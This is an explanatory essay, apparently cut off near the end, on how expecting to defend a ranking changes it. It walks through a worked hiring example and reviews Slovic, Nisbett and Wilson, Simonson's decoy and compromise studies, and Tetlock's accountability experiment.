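# How expecting to defend a ranking can change the ranking

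## How giving reasons can change a ranking

People often have to rank things for someone else and explain the order they chose. Managers rank job candidates, referees rank grant proposals, and companies that train AI systems pay people to rank the systems' answers, sometimes with written reasons. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied whether having to give reasons changes the ranking.

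A member of a hiring panel interviews three candidates and ranks them in her head on the way home. The next morning she must read out a ranking to her colleagues and explain it, and she puts last the candidate she had put first. She may still think he is the best of the three but not want to argue for "something about the way he listened", or she may have changed her mind while preparing what to say. Her colleagues can't tell from the ranking which of these happened.

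Her private ranking is the order she would give if nobody could connect it with her. Her stated ranking is the order she reads out, which may or may not match the private one. A stated reason is anything she says in support of the ranking, whether or not it helped to produce it. Anticipated justification means that she expects, while still forming her judgement, to have to defend it to others. Psychologists call this condition accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, take their definition from the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, for whom the expectation can be explicit or implicit and covers feelings and actions as well as beliefs. The condition therefore starts before anyone asks a question: if the panel member knows about the meeting, she is already accountable on the way home.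 (The political philosophers' principle of public justification, which Garofalo (2023), in *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification*, explains as the demand that state action rest on reasons all reasonable citizens can accept, is a different matter: a norm for laws, with no claim about how anyone's ranking moves.)

### Four routes from reasons to ranking

The need to give reasons could change the panel member's order in at least four ways.

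1. The reporting route: she reports a different order and thinks the same as before.
2. The weighting route: attributes that are easy to put into words gain weight in her thinking, at the expense of attributes that are hard to put into words.
3. The search route: she looks for arguments that her colleagues will accept, and what she finds moves her.
4. The commitment route: having given her reasons, she sticks to them and to the order they support.

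When social pressure leads someone to report a ranking that differs from her real preferences, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification. Her motive may be fear, or only a wish to keep the meeting short.

The weighting route doesn't need an audience, because composing reasons privately could have the same effect. This is why an experiment on people's private reasons for liking posters is relevant to it. The search route does depend on the audience, because she would look for different arguments for different colleagues. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, propose that people who face a hard choice often seek and construct reasons to resolve the conflict and to justify the choice "to themselves and to others". Their proposal covers both routes, and much of the difficulty in this subject is telling them apart.

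Commitment takes effect later than the other routes, so it can explain why her stated ranking lasts but not why it first differed from her private one. It could work, for example, through defensive bolstering, which means collecting arguments for a position one is already committed to. The routes can also follow one another. For instance, she names the safe candidate first for convenience, has to answer questions about him, and a month later believes what she said.

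### A worked example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Options A, B and C each have two scores, one for an attribute that is easy to defend, such as years of relevant experience, and one for an attribute that is hard to put into words, such as how someone listens. A person ranking them multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute and adds the two results.

| Option | Easy to defend | Hard to put into words | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
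| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With a weight of 0.3 on the easy attribute and 0.7 on the hard one, A scores 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5, and the order is A, C, B. If she swaps the weights, the order is B, C, A. This is the weighting route, and it reverses the ranking even though her rating of each candidate on each attribute has not changed.

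If the easy attribute has weight *w* and the hard one has weight 1 − *w*, then A's total is 9 − 5*w*, B's is 5 + 3*w*, and C's is always 6. A and B tie at 6.5 when the weights are equal, so a small shift can change the winner for someone who starts near the middle. For example, raising *w* from 0.45 to 0.55 puts B first instead of A. Reversing the whole ranking takes a larger shift, from below one third to above 0.6.

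In the reporting route, her weights stay at 0.3 and 0.7, so her private ranking remains A, C, B. She expects questions about A that she cannot answer, works out which order would be easiest to defend, and reads out B, C, A. Her stated ranking is the same as in the weighting route, and she could give exactly the same reasons for it.

The search route can produce the same result by changing the scores while her private weights stay the same. As she searches B's file for arguments, she raises B's score on the hard attribute from 5 to 7, and on reflection she lowers A's from 9 to 6. The totals are now 7.3 for B, 6.0 for C and 5.4 for A. A search could also shift the weights. Nobody at the meeting can tell from her statement which of these things happened.

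Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted computational models to people's choices between homes and between films, and a weighted sum described only 40% of participants. The others used shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute. If anything, this makes reversals easier. Ranking the options only by the hard attribute in the table gives A, C, B, and ranking them only by the easy one gives B, C, A, so switching attributes has the same effect as the large change in weights above.

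### Whether a ranking exists before the question

The example assumes that the panel member starts with a private ranking based on definite weights. That is probably false for many real decisions. Psychologists use the term "preference construction" for working out a preference when asked, rather than recalling one that already exists.

In *The Construction of Preference*, a review of two decades of experiments, Slovic argues that people have no "master list" from which to read the answer when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He uses a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences fits the third umpire best, at least for options of this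 kind.

If a ranking already exists, two equivalent ways of asking for it should produce the same order. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, each with some risk of a loss. Players chose the two bets about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet then asked a higher price to sell the other, so their prices reversed the order of their choices. The economists Grether and Plott, who set out to discredit the finding, listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, designed experiments to address them, and still found the reversals.

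Another experiment in Slovic's review is closer to the panel's problem. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers inferred from those answers which programme each person would choose, and only 4% of the inferred choices favoured the one that saved more lives. Their explanation is that people who are asked to choose tend to go by the most important attribute, which is easier than weighing one attribute against another and also easier to justify.

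The same effect appears when options are tied. In earlier experiments by Slovic, participants adjusted pairs of options until they were equal in value, then chose between them in a later session. They tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than choosing at random as people with a real tie might. Slovic attributed this to that option being easier to justify. Options A and B are also tied at equal weights.

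These results make the weighting route plausible but do not establish it. The researchers varied the form of the question, not the presence of an audience, so justification is a possible explanation of the results that they did not test directly. The most important attribute is also not always the easiest to defend. It is in the road safety problem, since few people would be embarrassed to say that they wanted to save lives, but in the hiring example the panel member cannot describe the attribute that matters most to her. An experiment by Irwin and colleagues, also in Slovic's review, likewise varied the question rather than the audience. They asked people about better air quality and a better computer, and 41% chose the clean air but put a higher cash value on the computer. Slovic's explanation, which he qualifies with "presumably", is that choice calls for reasons and the nobler reasons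 favour clean air.

Two teams of economists did eventually eliminate the reversals, in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently settle into a stable order when they meet the same options repeatedly, but a hiring panel meets its candidates once.

If people form their preferences while being questioned, "the true ranking" may not exist before the question. The panel member's private ranking can still be defined as the one she would give under certain conditions, but a confidential choice and a confidential score could produce different private rankings. The effect of justification also becomes harder to call a distortion. Slovic cites a proposal by Gregory, Lichtenstein and himself that researchers who survey the public about the value of the environment should work as architects, not archaeologists, and help people build a value they can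 defend. On that view, the ranking she reaches after preparing her reasons might be the better considered one. That depends on whether the preparation reminded her of something she had forgotten or only made her neglect considerations she couldn't put into words.

### What people know about their own reasons

If we ask her which route she took, her answer may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic grounds for this doubt. In one of its studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and virtually all of them denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

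A study by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, is close to the hiring case. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors between readers: whether the applicant was good-looking, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, then said how each factor had affected each judgement. Their reports were very accurate for intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between reported and actual effects, but inaccurate for the other judgements, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility.

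Other people, who had not read any file, guessed how such details would affect anyone's judgement. Their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports and agreed closely with them (the correlations ran from 0.77 to 0.99). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had relied on common ideas about what tends to influence such a judgement, rather than looking inward, and were right where those ideas were right. A panel member who explains her ranking by citing the candidates' credentials may be doing the same.

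Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report accurately. Critics later reanalysed the applicant data and found signs that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself, and that introspection should be expected to reveal only the deciding. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does little to help anyone find out whether an audience changed a ranking, because that is a question about causes.

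The experiments by Morris and colleagues challenge the pessimistic reading more seriously. Participants made 100 choices between options with nine attributes each, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights in models fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Many people in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had expected the two groups to be equally accurate in general.

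Both sets of results can be right. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had defined and named, such as home size or kitchen quality, but people don't think of position on a table as a reason for liking stockings. The panel member can probably say how heavily she weighed experience. It is much less clear that she can say how heavily she weighed the manner of listening, or whether the meeting changed either weight.

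An older experiment suggests that she might not notice the change. Bem and McConnell, whose work Nisbett and Wilson describe, had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had chosen to write the essay moved towards its position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same opinion then, while a control group remembered correctly. Someone whose ranking changed through the search route or the commitment route could therefore sincerely say that it hadn't.

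### Comparisons that separate the routes

Since the panel member's own account will not settle the question, researchers have to compare the rankings that people give under different conditions.

The simplest test has one group rank in confidence and another rank knowing that they will have to defend the result. A difference between the groups shows that the audience matters, but not whether it changed what people think or only what they say, because the confidential group never prepared a defence. A better design has everyone prepare a defence, then tells half of them at the last moment that their answers will be confidential after all. If expecting an audience changes only what people report, that half will go back to A, C, B while the others state B, C, A. If preparing a defence changed what people think, both halves will give B, C, A. Both designs work only if people believe the promise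 of confidentiality.

Researchers can also vary the order of the tasks. Some people write their reasons before they rank, while others rank first and are then unexpectedly asked for reasons. The second group's written reasons cannot have influenced its ranking, so if the first group ranks differently, the writing made the difference. The request must be a surprise, because people who expect it may start composing an answer before they rank. To separate weighting from search, researchers can change the listener. People who search for acceptable arguments should shift their rankings in different directions for colleagues who value experience and colleagues who value manner, whereas weighting favours whatever is easy to say, whoever is listening.

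Asking people to rank the options again some weeks later, in confidence, mainly tests for commitment. A person who only reported a different order should return to A, C, B once the audience has gone. A person who has become committed to her reasons should stay with B, C, A, and this should be more common among people who spoke at the meeting than among people who prepared the same reasons but never had to give them. A change in weights might fade as people forget the reasons. People may also construct the later ranking on the spot, and some will change their order for reasons unrelated to the meeting. Researchers therefore need another group that ranks twice and never gives reasons, or they will mistake ordinary inconsistency for a fading effect of the reasons.

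## Students who expected to defend product choices in class

In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson compared marketing students who answered in confidence with others who expected to defend their answers. Both groups made choices within product categories such as beers, cars and televisions. Simonson thought the audience would matter most when the options themselves offered a ready-made argument, so he designed two kinds of choice that did. He analysed only each student's first choice, so his results concern the top of a ranking.

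### How a third option can supply a reason

Suppose a shop sells two six-packs of beer, one for $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and one for $2.80 with a rating of 75. A buyer has to decide whether ten more points of quality are worth another 90 cents. The shop then adds a third six-pack for $3.10, also rated 75. Nobody should want it, because the $2.80 beer is just as good and cheaper. Decision researchers call the new beer a decoy and say that the $2.80 beer dominates it, meaning that the $2.80 beer is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The $1.90 beer does not dominate the decoy, because its quality is lower.

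Most formal models of choice include a condition called regularity, under which adding an option cannot make people more likely to choose one that was already there. Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982 that decoys violate this condition, a result known as the attraction effect. More people choose the $2.80 beer when the $3.10 beer is added.

Simonson's explanation starts from what a student could say in class. A student who defends the $2.80 beer by saying that quality matters more than price may meet a classmate who thinks the opposite. The student could instead say that it beats the $3.10 beer, which is true whatever the classmate's tastes are. This argument obviously leaves out the $1.90 beer, the real rival, but Simonson thinks it can still break a tie. He adds that people often judge a decision without hearing the reasons for it, so a student might also expect the class to be impressed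 by the one comparison that has a clear winner.

In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one of the set, even if no option is inferior. Simonson used three mouthwashes, rated 60, 70 and 80 for fresh breath and 80, 70 and 60 for killing germs. If the class cares only about breath, a student who picked the best germ-killer is 20 points short of the best choice, and a student who picked the best breath-freshener runs the same risk with a class that cares only about germs. The middle mouthwash is never more than 10 points short, so it is the safest pick for someone who cannot predict the class's tastes. It is also easier to defend. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) similarly says that an option combining both attributes may be the easiest to justify for a buyer who is unsure which matters more.

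Nobody had predicted the compromise effect from existing models, and one well-known tendency works against it. A new product usually takes most of its buyers from the product it most resembles, so adding a similar product should draw buyers away from the option that ends up in the middle.

### What the students chose

In Study 1, 372 students took part during classes at three universities in the southeastern United States. They rated how important various product attributes were to them, then made choices from 12 sets as if shopping for themselves. Simonson randomly assigned them to two groups. He promised one group total confidentiality and told them not to write their names. He told the other group that a booklet would list everyone's choices by last name, that the class would evaluate them, and that they might have to justify their decisions. These students printed their names and initialled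 every page of choices.

Each group received three versions of the questionnaire. For the beers, one version offered only the two original six-packs, another added the $3.10 beer, and a third added a $2.20 beer rated 65, which made the $1.90 beer look good instead. The cars followed the same pattern, with one car that had a smoother ride and another that used less fuel. The table shows the share of students who chose each option.

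| Option | Condition | No decoy | Decoy that favours this option | Decoy that favours its rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper beer | Confidential | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| Cheaper beer | Named | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| Better beer | Confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| Better beer | Named | 73% | 87% | 53% |
| Smoother car | Confidential | 33% | 59% | 29% |
| Smoother car | Named | 44% | 65% | 17% |
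| Economical car | Confidential | 67% | 69% | 31% |
| Economical car | Named | 56% | 83% | 34% |

In both conditions, every option had a larger share when the decoy favored it than when the decoy favored its rival. This increase was on average 17 percentage points larger among the students who had given their names. When the options were tested individually, only the extra increase for the better beer was significant at the 5% level.

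Simonson pooled these choices in a logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. The model gives each option a score, and the odds of choosing one option over another are *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the difference between their scores. The score included the option's value to the student, estimated from the importance ratings. Dominating another option added 1.17 to the score, plus a further 0.44 if the student expected to justify the choice. Dominance therefore multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 3.2 (*e* to the power of 1.17) when choices were confidential, and by about 5.0 (*e* to the power of 1.61) when students expected to justify them. Ignoring the few people who choose the decoy, someone otherwise equally likely to choose either of two beers would pick the dominating one about 76% of the time if the choice was confidential and 83% of the time if they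 expected to justify it.

The estimate of 0.44 is not very precise. Its standard error is 0.19, so the extra multiplier due to the audience could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07, which is almost no effect, to 2.25. The model also treats each student's beer choice and car choice as separate observations, which may make the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Guessing what the class would think

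The audience made a clear difference only when a decoy favoured the better beer. In that case, 87% of the named students chose the better beer, against 67% of those who chose in confidence. When a decoy favoured the cheaper beer, 44% of the named students chose the cheaper one, against 42% in confidence. Simonson suggests that many students expected the class to think more highly of someone who chose the better beer.

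The column without a decoy supports him and makes it possible to separate two influences. With no decoy, 73% of the named students chose the better beer, compared with 64% of those who chose in confidence. A decoy favouring the better beer added 14 points to its share in the named group and 3 in the confidential group. A decoy favouring the cheaper beer added 17 and 6. By this arithmetic, the audience increased a decoy's effect by 11 points, whichever beer it favoured, and separately moved 9 points from the cheaper beer to the better one. These add up to the 20-point gap for the better beer, but nearly cancel for the cheaper one, leaving a gap of 2 points.

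If the groups were of equal size, each percentage is based on about 62 students, and a 9-point gap between two such groups could easily be chance. The car results also don't divide as neatly, since by the same calculation expecting an audience increased the decoy's effect by 25 points for the economical car and reduced it by 5 points for the smoother one. So the two forces are a way to interpret the beer result, and the study didn't measure them separately.

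Still, the beer choices show that people who expect an audience don't always choose whatever is easiest to defend. The students had an argument for the cheaper beer that no classmate could dispute, but they seem to have weighed it against a guess about what classmates admire. That guess may have been wrong, since nobody checked whether the class would have looked down on a $1.90 six-pack. Simonson expects people to rely even less on dominance when they know the listener's tastes, as they usually do with a spouse.

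A shift towards choices this particular class would approve of fits the search route better than the weighting route. Alternatively, students who would have bought the cheaper beer may simply have misreported their choice.

### The prediction that did not hold up

The compromise effect itself was strong. Across five product categories, options gained an average of 17.5 points when they were in the middle, and nine of the eleven comparisons were statistically significant. A $299 television, for example, took 23% of choices when it was not the middle option and 48% when it was. The effect appeared even when the option that put another in the middle was unavailable. Half the students chose an apartment six miles away in fair condition over one further away in better condition. When the questionnaire also described a nearer, shabbier apartment that nobody could rent, 66% chose the one six miles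 away. This is useful evidence because an unavailable apartment can't draw choices away from a similar one, so competition between similar products doesn't affect the result.

But the audience did not reliably strengthen the effect. It did in a pilot study with 147 students, but in Study 1 the gain from being in the middle was on average only 2.6 points larger in the named group. Depending on the product, the difference ranged from 24 points in one direction to 7 in the other. In the logit model, being the middle option multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.9 among students who chose in confidence and 2.0 in the named group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

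The prediction may have failed because the students did not take the warning seriously. At the end, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they thought they were to have to justify their choices to the class. The named group averaged 4.20 and the confidential group 2.19. At two of the three universities, the two groups barely differed on such questions. The warning had worked better at Simonson's own university, and when he analysed those students separately, expecting to justify their choices did strengthen the compromise effect. That fits his explanation, but a result from one subgroup is weak support for a prediction that failed in the whole sample.

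Study 2 suggests another explanation. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would react to particular choices, rating how likely each choice was to be criticized and how hard it would be to justify. He also had them consider the same products with the third option removed, to separate the effect of the set of options from the appeal of the product. The students expected a dominating option to attract less criticism and be easier to justify. They also expected a middle option to attract less criticism, but not to be significantly easier to justify.

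Their comments explain the difference. Many called middle choices safe and said they showed that the chooser had considered both attributes. Others described people who habitually choose them as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. Asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 picked a student who tends to avoid the middle and 35 picked one who tends to choose it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to choose the middle option, while someone who expects to argue for the choice may want an option that is best on one attribute. Simonson's instructions mentioned both evaluation and justification, which may have given the named students conflicting motives.

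### Choosing aloud

Study 1 can't show whether the audience changed the students' thinking or only what they wrote, because nobody later asked the named students in confidence which beer they would buy.

In his last study, Simonson paid graduate students to think aloud while they made similar choices, though they did not expect to defend them in class. He analysed what 21 of them said. One student, choosing a supermarket, had rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4. Supermarket A was the nearest and had the least variety. C had the most variety and was further away than A, but it dominated B, which was half a mile further away than C and had less variety. The student first chose A because distance was very important, and scored it 7. After comparing C with B, the student switched to C, scored it 8, and lowered A's score to 6, although A's distance had not changed.

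The dominance relation changed this one student's evaluation even though the student did not expect to defend the choice in class. The case resembles the search route. However, the student was speaking for a researcher, so even this choice was not entirely private.

The other recordings support the same conclusion. Students chose a dominating option in 68 of 82 decisions. In 27 of these, they began by saying that one attribute mattered more, and 82% of those choices agreed with the importance ratings they had given earlier. Only 39% of the choices without such an opening statement did. Those choices also took more words, and students more often called them difficult. Simonson concludes that people rely on dominance when weighing the attributes hasn't settled the choice. The comparison is partly circular, though, because he sorted the decisions by whether people began by ranking the attributes,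 and those who did would be expected to finish sooner and keep to their ranking.

The recordings are evidence against the idea that people choose a dominating option to save effort. People who took the dominating option without declaring a priority worked longer. In Study 1, the named students, who were more susceptible to decoys, spent 25.7 minutes on the questionnaire, compared with 23.0 minutes in the confidential group.

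### Two theories of why reasons matter

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky later made these results part of their account of reason-based choice. The older approach assigns each option a value and assumes people choose the one with the highest. In many situations the two approaches cannot be told apart. In Simonson's example, a person who buys a loaf of bread because it tastes good is following a reason and also choosing the option with the higher value. Decoys and middle options help distinguish the two approaches because they add a reason to choose a product without changing the product.

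In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the main function of reasoning is to produce arguments that convince other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. This would explain why people are good at finding support for their own side. When people reason before a decision, the same ability leads them towards the option that is easiest to justify, which may not be the best one.

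The accounts overlap, but they explain private choices differently. In reason-based choice, people choosing alone look for reasons because the choice is hard. For Mercier and Sperber, private reasoning uses an ability adapted to argument, so it should favour defensible options even when no defence will be needed. Both accounts are consistent with an attraction effect that appeared in the confidential group and was stronger in the named group. Simonson suggested that people absorb other people's standards and apply them when alone, which is close to Mercier and Sperber's view.

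A weakness of both is that it's hard to predict which reasons people will find convincing. Simonson concedes this about the cheaper beer. The same problem affects another of the theory's main experiments, in which Shafir offered people a choice between a bland option and one with strong good and bad features, in problems that ranged from child custody to ice cream. *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* (Shafir and Cheek, 2024) reports that more people picked the mixed option than the bland one, both when asked which to choose and when asked which to reject. Its good features gave reasons to choose it, and its bad features gave reasons to reject it.

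Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one mixed outcome. One of the failures, in the large project Many Labs 2, found a small effect in the opposite direction. Shafir and Cheek reply that the original pattern returns when they update the options' attributes. They may be right, since what people find attractive in a holiday or a parent can change in thirty years. But a theory is harder to refute if researchers have to change the materials after a failed test to find the effect.

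### Options without numbers

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and concluded that the attraction effect may be largely confined to options presented as tables of numbers. They found the effect in four of five tests that gave every attribute as a number, but in none of the 27 studies in which people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute.

In one of these, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted grape at half strength. The diluted drink should have made normal grape more appealing, but the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Simonson could reply that people who have just tasted the drinks know which they like, so they don't need the diluted one to help them decide.

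That reply works less well for the team's experiment with bets. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and for some of them the researchers added a 28% chance of $30 as a decoy. When the chances were given as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When the same chances were shown on a shaded wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. In both versions, the argument for the $33 bet over the $30 bet is that it offers $3 more at the same chance. People evidently saw this, because almost nobody chose the $30 bet, and in a related study people's estimates of the chances from the wheels were nearly exact. If a good argument were enough to produce the attraction effect, the wheels should have produced it too.

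Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed that the attraction effect can occur without numerals. They asked people to imagine buying olive oil and showed them photographs of a large bottle and a cheaper small one, both full. Some people also saw a decoy, a partly filled bottle of one of the two sizes. The large decoy raised the share choosing the full large bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%, and the small decoy raised the share choosing the full small bottle from 57.5% to 80.1%. The effect also appeared when people compared distances from two speakers on a seating plan.

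Their explanation is that the effect depends on attributes people can perceive as more or less of something, such as volume or distance. Colour is different, because a green bottle cannot look twice as green as a red one. With attributes like colour, the team found the reverse of the attraction effect. This may explain many of the failures that Frederick and colleagues reported, including the one with Kool-Aid, but the result with the wheels remains unexplained, because a shaded area is also a magnitude.

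The contrast between magnitudes could also explain the attraction effect without people looking for reasons. A full bottle may look fuller beside a half-empty one, or seem a better buy. Brendl and colleagues point out that the effect also occurs in animals, which don't have to justify their choices to anyone. Some of it therefore probably comes from perception or from how the brain compares quantities.

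These experiments don't directly contradict Simonson's main result, which concerns the difference between two groups that saw identical tables of numbers. A contrast between magnitudes should affect both groups alike, unless students who expect an audience study the numbers more closely. But the experiments do limit how widely his result applies. It applies most directly to rankings that people make from score sheets and specifications, as when a hiring panel compares candidates on a grid of ratings, and less directly when a panel member relies on memories of three conversations.

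### Attempts to repeat the result

A search found no direct replications of Simonson's comparison between students whose choices were confidential and students who were named. The closest related experiments had conflicting results. In a 2006 experiment by Slaughter, Bagger and Li, people acted as managers choosing a salesperson, and a decoy had an effect only when they expected to be held accountable.

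A weaker result came from a study of business students who chose between imaginary jobs or job candidates. Some were told that they would write an explanation for a graduate student to evaluate, and might be interviewed about it. With a decoy present, 76% of them chose the option it favoured, compared with 68% of students who had not been warned, but the difference was not significant. The difference was larger for job candidates (83% against 66%), but still not significant. Only about half of the warned students reported expecting to explain themselves, so this test shares the weakness of Simonson's.

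In the same study, students prompted to justify their choice to themselves, by first reading that they might regret it, were much less susceptible to the decoy. That would count against any theory in which private and public justification have the same effect. But Xiao (2021), in *Revisiting the decoy effect*, repeated the regret experiment and found a much smaller decoy effect than the original, and insufficient evidence that thinking about regret reduced it. FORRT's *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* classes the replication as mixed. Xiao did not repeat the condition in which students expected to explain their choices to someone else.

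In 2000, Simonson and Stephen Nowlis reported that being evaluated by others and having to provide reasons change the attraction effect in opposite directions. The students in the 1989 study had been told about both, so we cannot tell from their choices how much each contributed.

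## Political opinions prepared for a liberal, a conservative or an unknown listener

Simonson's students had to guess what their classmates would admire, but Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, told some participants what their listener believed and told others nothing about the listener. They collected participants' thoughts as well as their answers, which gives some evidence on whether the audience changed people's thinking. Participants rated public policies one at a time rather than ranking them, but a shift in ratings could easily change a ranking.

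### Three ways to prepare for a listener

Earlier research on accountability seemed contradictory. Negotiators who expected to justify a deal to the people they represented found it harder to compromise, probably because they wanted to look strong. In other experiments, people who expected to justify a judgement paid more attention to the evidence and made some common errors less often. In a study by Fox and Staw, decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

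Tetlock proposed that people's response depends on whether they know the listener's views and whether they have already taken a position. He assumed that people like to save mental effort. If they know the listener's views and are not yet committed, the easiest thing is to adopt those views without weighing the arguments. Tetlock calls this mental shortcut the acceptability heuristic. If they don't know the listener's views, they can't do this, so they try to think of the objections that different critics might raise. He calls this preemptive self-criticism. If they have already committed themselves, changing their minds could look weak, so they justify the position they took, which he calls defensive bolstering.

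In the hiring example, a panel member who knows that her colleagues value experience would move the experienced candidate up. If she didn't know what they valued, she would consider the objections to each candidate. If she had already emailed her ranking to everyone, she would look for arguments to support it. People can also mix these responses, for instance by guessing an unknown listener's view and moving towards it while preparing for objections.

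People might also adopt a listener's view because they imagine how the listener thinks. Someone who expects to talk to a liberal may think of liberal arguments this way, and then take them as a sign of what she herself believes. This takes effort, so it should happen mainly when people have had time to think. If people instead adopt the listener's view as a shortcut, they should do so just as much without that time. The researchers designed their experiment to tell the two explanations apart.

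### The experiment

The 325 participants gave their opinions on affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and capital punishment. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups of about 40.

The researchers told the groups with no audience that their answers would be confidential and untraceable, and that researchers at another institution would analyse them. These participants identified themselves only by a number they chose. The other groups received the same instructions but also learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some heard nothing about this partner's views. Others heard that the partner was consistently liberal, favouring affirmative action and the nuclear freeze and opposing capital punishment and tuition. The rest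 heard that the partner was a conservative with the opposite views.

Half the participants had five minutes to write down their thoughts and feelings about the issues before they rated the policies. The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. All the participants knew from the start whether they would have to justify their opinions, and to whom. They rated each policy on three seven-point scales: unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. The researchers combined these ratings into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores for more liberal attitudes.

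People who expected a conversation were told that their partner would see their ratings and that the conversation would be about those ratings. The written thoughts were collected under a promise of confidentiality, so they are closer to a record of what people privately thought.

The warning seems to have worked better than Simonson's. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who expected a conversation rated their nervousness at 4.30 on average, compared with 3.11 for the others. Those who expected a conversation also liked the experiment more.

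### Scoring the thoughts

The researchers scored each text from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which combines differentiation (the number of distinct considerations a writer recognises) and integration (the extent to which the writer connects them).

One participant wrote that capital punishment is barbaric, that a civilised society doesn't kill to avenge crimes however evil they are, and that it was hard to see why anyone failed to understand this. That text scored 1. Another participant was torn, because some crimes seemed to call for execution but imperfect courts might execute an innocent person. This text scored 3 because it recognised two considerations but did not say how to settle the conflict between them. Higher scores require some explanation of how the considerations are related, and no text reached 7.

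The score does not depend on which side the writer takes. Someone who supports executions and mentions only the need to deter murder would also show low complexity. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than 30 years of research, describes the score as a measure of someone's thinking in a specific situation rather than a fixed trait.

Two people scored the texts and mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.87. One of them didn't know the hypotheses or which group each text came from, and the researchers used that person's score whenever the two disagreed. The researchers also had judges sort the thoughts into liberal, conservative and neutral ones, then calculated what share came from the political side the writer had mentioned more. For example, four liberal thoughts and one conservative thought give 0.80. This share appears in the table as "one-sidedness".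 It correlates strongly with complexity (−0.80), so the two measures should not count as independent evidence.

| Order of tasks | Listener | Complexity | One-sidedness | Liberal thoughts | Conservative thoughts | Attitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 1.64 | 0.89 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 5.49 |
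| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 4.37 |
| Attitudes first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 2.26 | 0.71 | 4.64 |
| Attitudes first | Unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 2.08 | 0.59 | 4.50 |
| Attitudes first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.02 | 0.79 | 4.71 |
| Attitudes first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 2.28 | 0.61 | 4.67 |

### Writing before taking a stand

Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those with an unknown listener wrote the most complex texts, averaging 2.05 compared with 1.56 for those with no listener. The difference was statistically significant overall and on three of the four issues, with a similar trend on tuition. But 2.05 is still low, well below the 3 given to an example whose writer only admitted to being torn.

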